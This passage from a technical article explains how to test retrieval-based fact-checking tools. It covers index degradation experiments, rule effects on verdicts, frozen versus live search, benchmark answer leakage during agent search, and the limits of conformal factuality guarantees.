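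A test like this doesn't stay fresh for long. Models trained a year later may know the answers, and developers then need new questions.

### Damaging the index on purpose

A tester can also find out how a tool behaves when its lookup fails by causing the failure. There are several ways to degrade an index while the claims and the judge stay the same:

- To age it, the tester restores an earlier copy of the whole index, or of only the pages that have changed.
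- To create gaps, the tester deletes the documents that settle a claim, along with any copies and reports that repeat the same fact.
- To worsen the ranking, the tester moves the deciding passage down the list, first within the packet and then out of it.

After a deletion, a fact-checker should abstain. Ageing is harder to handle because the old page still looks like a complete answer, and even a good judge may approve the old page's $60 unless another passage contradicts it. The result shows how well dates, conflicting pages and the judge's memory protect the tool. The tester should also include claims about unchanged facts, to check that a cautious tool is not abstaining on everything.

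Deletion also supplies a number missing from the three-condition test. Suppose the tool scores 40% after the tester deletes all the deciding documents. In the formula ra + (1 − r)b, b is then 0.40, a is 0.82 and the tool's ordinary accuracy is 0.65, so

r = (0.65 − 0.40) / (0.82 − 0.40) ≈ 0.60

The search therefore finds the needed evidence for about 60% of claims. The judge scores 55% from memory, so search improves its score as long as r stays above (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.82 − 0.40) ≈ 0.36. The index could get considerably worse before the developer would be better off without it. This calculation assumes that the judge uses retrieved passages as well as it uses reference evidence.

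*LiveBrowseComp* reports a test on BrowseComp-Plus in which researchers removed the documents that annotators had marked as useful. Six models could still search, but they found only irrelevant or misleading text. On average, they answered 6.2% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without search. MiniMax M2.5 dropped from 44.5% without search to 8.0% with it.

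The paper treats this as a failure, arguing that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when the search finds nothing. For a fact-checker, dropping such an answer could be the right behaviour. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't show whether the models abstained or were misled. A tester needs to record those outcomes separately.

In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) defined the correct response before they ran their tests. A model should answer correctly if it can do so without documents, whatever it retrieves, or if the documents contain the answer. Otherwise, it should reply that the information is missing. They added typing errors and irrelevant text to the questions. They also deleted the answer from documents, reworded documents by translating them into another language and back, and tried the top three results from each of three embedding models.

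On 6,000 questions about company, economic and policy reports, the nine models followed the rule in 42% to 57% of cases. Larger models did not always do better, and GPT-4.1 mini scored below the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. The study describes changes to documents as the weakest point for every model, but in its figures two of the nine did worse with the real search results than with those changes.

The rule rewards a model for answering from memory when the document lacks the answer, so it doesn't suit a fact-checker that must cite a source and should therefore abstain. The automatic scoring is also a concern, because it accepts an answer whose embedding is close enough to that of the correct one. Two sentences that differ only in the fee they state may well pass as a match, so a test of dated facts should compare the values themselves.

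Small effects of damage are easy to confuse with ordinary variation. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, removing the reranker left the same passages in the packet for 99 of 100 AVeriTeC claims, though it changed their order for 31. Accuracy fell from 65% to 61%, but rerunning an unchanged set-up had shifted accuracy on FEVER by as much. Before damaging the tool, a tester should therefore run it at least twice to see how much its results vary.

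### Verdicts before and after the rules

An abstention in these tests may come from the judge or from a rule that overrides it, so the tool should save the judge's verdict before applying any rules, as Pavlíček and colleagues did with their fact-checker.

Such rules can have a worse effect when the search is poor. With small stores of reference evidence, the rules changed 24 of 293 verdicts, and 10 of those 24 had been correct. With the full collections, they changed 37 verdicts, 20 of which had been correct.

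A rule's effect on accuracy also depends on the judge. Across the ten judges that received identical packets, the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and added 22. One judge gained four correct verdicts overall and another lost fifteen, mostly because it often reported that the evidence covered too little of the claim. A developer who replaces the judge should therefore measure the effect of the rules again, even if they haven't changed.

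### Frozen and live search

Freezing retrieval lets a tester repeat a test exactly, but the saved results go out of date. Results saved in June will still give the Ruritanian fee as $60 in September, and a tool that answers $75 from newer knowledge may lose credit.

Testers also can't use saved results to check whether a tool writes good queries, because a new query has no saved results. If they freeze the whole document collection instead, each tool can run its own searches, as in BrowseComp-Plus, and testers can still repeat the test later.

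Testing with live search covers the service that users get, including its current index and its failures. But search results change from day to day, so a difference between two versions of the tool tested on different days may come from changes in the web rather than in the tool. Live search can also return pages that contain the test itself.

### When the search finds the test's own answers

Public test questions and their answers are often online, on sites that host datasets, in exam-preparation forums and in papers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels of exposure and built a detector for each:

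- Benchmark metadata leakage means that the search results include an address connected with the test, such as a dataset's page. A program detects it by matching addresses against known patterns.
- Question-context leakage means that a page contains the question's wording or the passage behind it, but not the answer. The program finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share and divides its length by the question's.
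- Explicit answer leakage means that a page contains both the question and the answer. A language model decides whether it does. On one dataset that people also labelled, this detector found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

Researchers ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. The most leaks occurred on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions from 2022, where the agent opened a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions.

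| What the agent found on MedMCQA | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of the test | 533 | 90.2% |
| Only an address connected with a test | 934 | 84.4% |
| The question's wording but not the answer | 115 | 61.7% |
| The answer | 507 | 94.9% |

Finding the answer was the only outcome associated with higher accuracy than finding nothing. Accuracy was low when the agent found the question's wording, but the wording probably doesn't confuse the agent. An agent that can't answer a question keeps searching, which makes it more likely to come across the question.

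Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those with no sign of leakage (20.8%). But the agent found the answer to only 3 of the 149, so leaked answers can explain at most 2 points of the gap. On MedMCQA and one other set, the agent scored higher on the questions with no sign of leakage than on the full set.

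The MedMCQA figures give a different estimate of how much the leaks raised the agent's overall score. If the agent would otherwise have answered the 507 leaked questions as accurately as the rest (about 85%), the leaks added 2.5 points. If it would have scored only 72% on them, its accuracy on the whole set without search, the leaks added about 5 points.

Frequent leaks don't always inflate a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so search added only 2 points. Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on those questions, apparently because it searches selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, but its leakage rate was 78% on questions written from PubMed articles.

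Fact-checking tests have a version of this problem, because their claims often come from websites that have already published a verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites work by Glockner and colleagues, who found such leaked evidence for most of the false claims in one dataset. Finding an earlier fact-check is a good way to check a claim in real use, and it spoils a test only if the tester wants to know how the tool handles claims that nobody has checked.

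Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same closed collection, that developers publish the queries and pages behind each answer, and that test owners restrict access to their questions. Blocking a list of known addresses is less effective because the list will miss forums and copies. A practical compromise is to compare versions of a tool on a frozen collection and then run a smaller live test with newly written claims.

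### Whether a statistical guarantee survives

Some developers want more than a test score. Conformal factuality is a method that promises, for example, that at least 90% of answers will contain no false claim. It does this by deleting doubtful claims from each answer, and it sets the standard for deletion as follows:

1. The developer collects answers to a set of calibration questions, splits them into claims and has each claim labelled true or false.
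2. A scoring model rates how well the evidence supports each claim.
3. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim, which is the score of its highest-rated false claim.
4. With n answers and a permitted failure rate α, the developer sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and picks number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. The tool then deletes every claim in a new answer that does not score above the chosen cut-off.

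Suppose an answer contains a true claim rated 0.95, a false one rated 0.80 and a true one rated 0.60. Removing the false claim requires a cut-off of 0.80, which also removes the true claim rated 0.60. With 99 calibration answers and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the developer picks the 90th lowest cut-off. If a new answer comes from the same mix as the calibration answers, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. The chosen cut-off therefore has at least a 90% chance of being high enough to remove the new answer's false claims.

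The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the scoring model is, but it does depend on new answers resembling the calibration answers. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a mismatch by setting the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applying it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of answers free of false claims could fall below the promised level, especially on mathematics problems.

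They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully correct answers fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored the share to the guaranteed level, but the cut-off became so strict that the tool returned many empty answers.

An empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims, so a tool that deletes every claim meets any guarantee of factuality. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question.

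Their experiments gave the models reference material that was sufficient by design, so they didn't directly test a change in retrieval. The method's logic suggests that such a change would break the guarantee. Suppose a developer calibrates a tool in May so that 90% of its answers contain no errors. In July, 10% of questions concern fees that have changed, but the index still holds the old pages. The scoring model rates the old fees highly because the pages support them, so the filter keeps them. If the other answers fail at the permitted rate of 10%, the total failure rate is 19% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10), and only 81% of answers contain no errors.

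The method's guarantee holds even when retrieval is poor, as long as retrieval stays the same. Poor retrieval during calibration leads to a stricter cut-off and shorter answers. A developer who changes the index, the retriever or the packet size should calibrate again with newly labelled answers. If the labels come from an answer key as old as the index, the new calibration will also miss the outdated fees.

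### What a tool's report should state

A reader can interpret a tool's score much better if the developer's report includes the following:

- the versions of the judge and retriever, the date of the index, how often it is refreshed, and the dates of the test claims and answer key
- accuracy with no evidence, retrieved evidence and reference evidence on the same claims, with the number of claims and the margin of error
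- the share of claims for which the packet contained all the reference evidence, since a faithfulness score can't show this
- the shares of correct verdicts, wrong verdicts and abstentions, separately for true and false claims, and before and after any rules that alter verdicts
- results on facts that have changed, and on an index with old pages or missing documents
- whether the search was frozen or live, and how the tester looked for leaked answers
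- how many verdicts change when the tester repeats the same run
- for a tool that searches logs, an estimate of the cases it missed, from planted cases and a random audit
- the date of the last full test, and whether the developer has repeated it on a fixed set of claims since the latest update to the index
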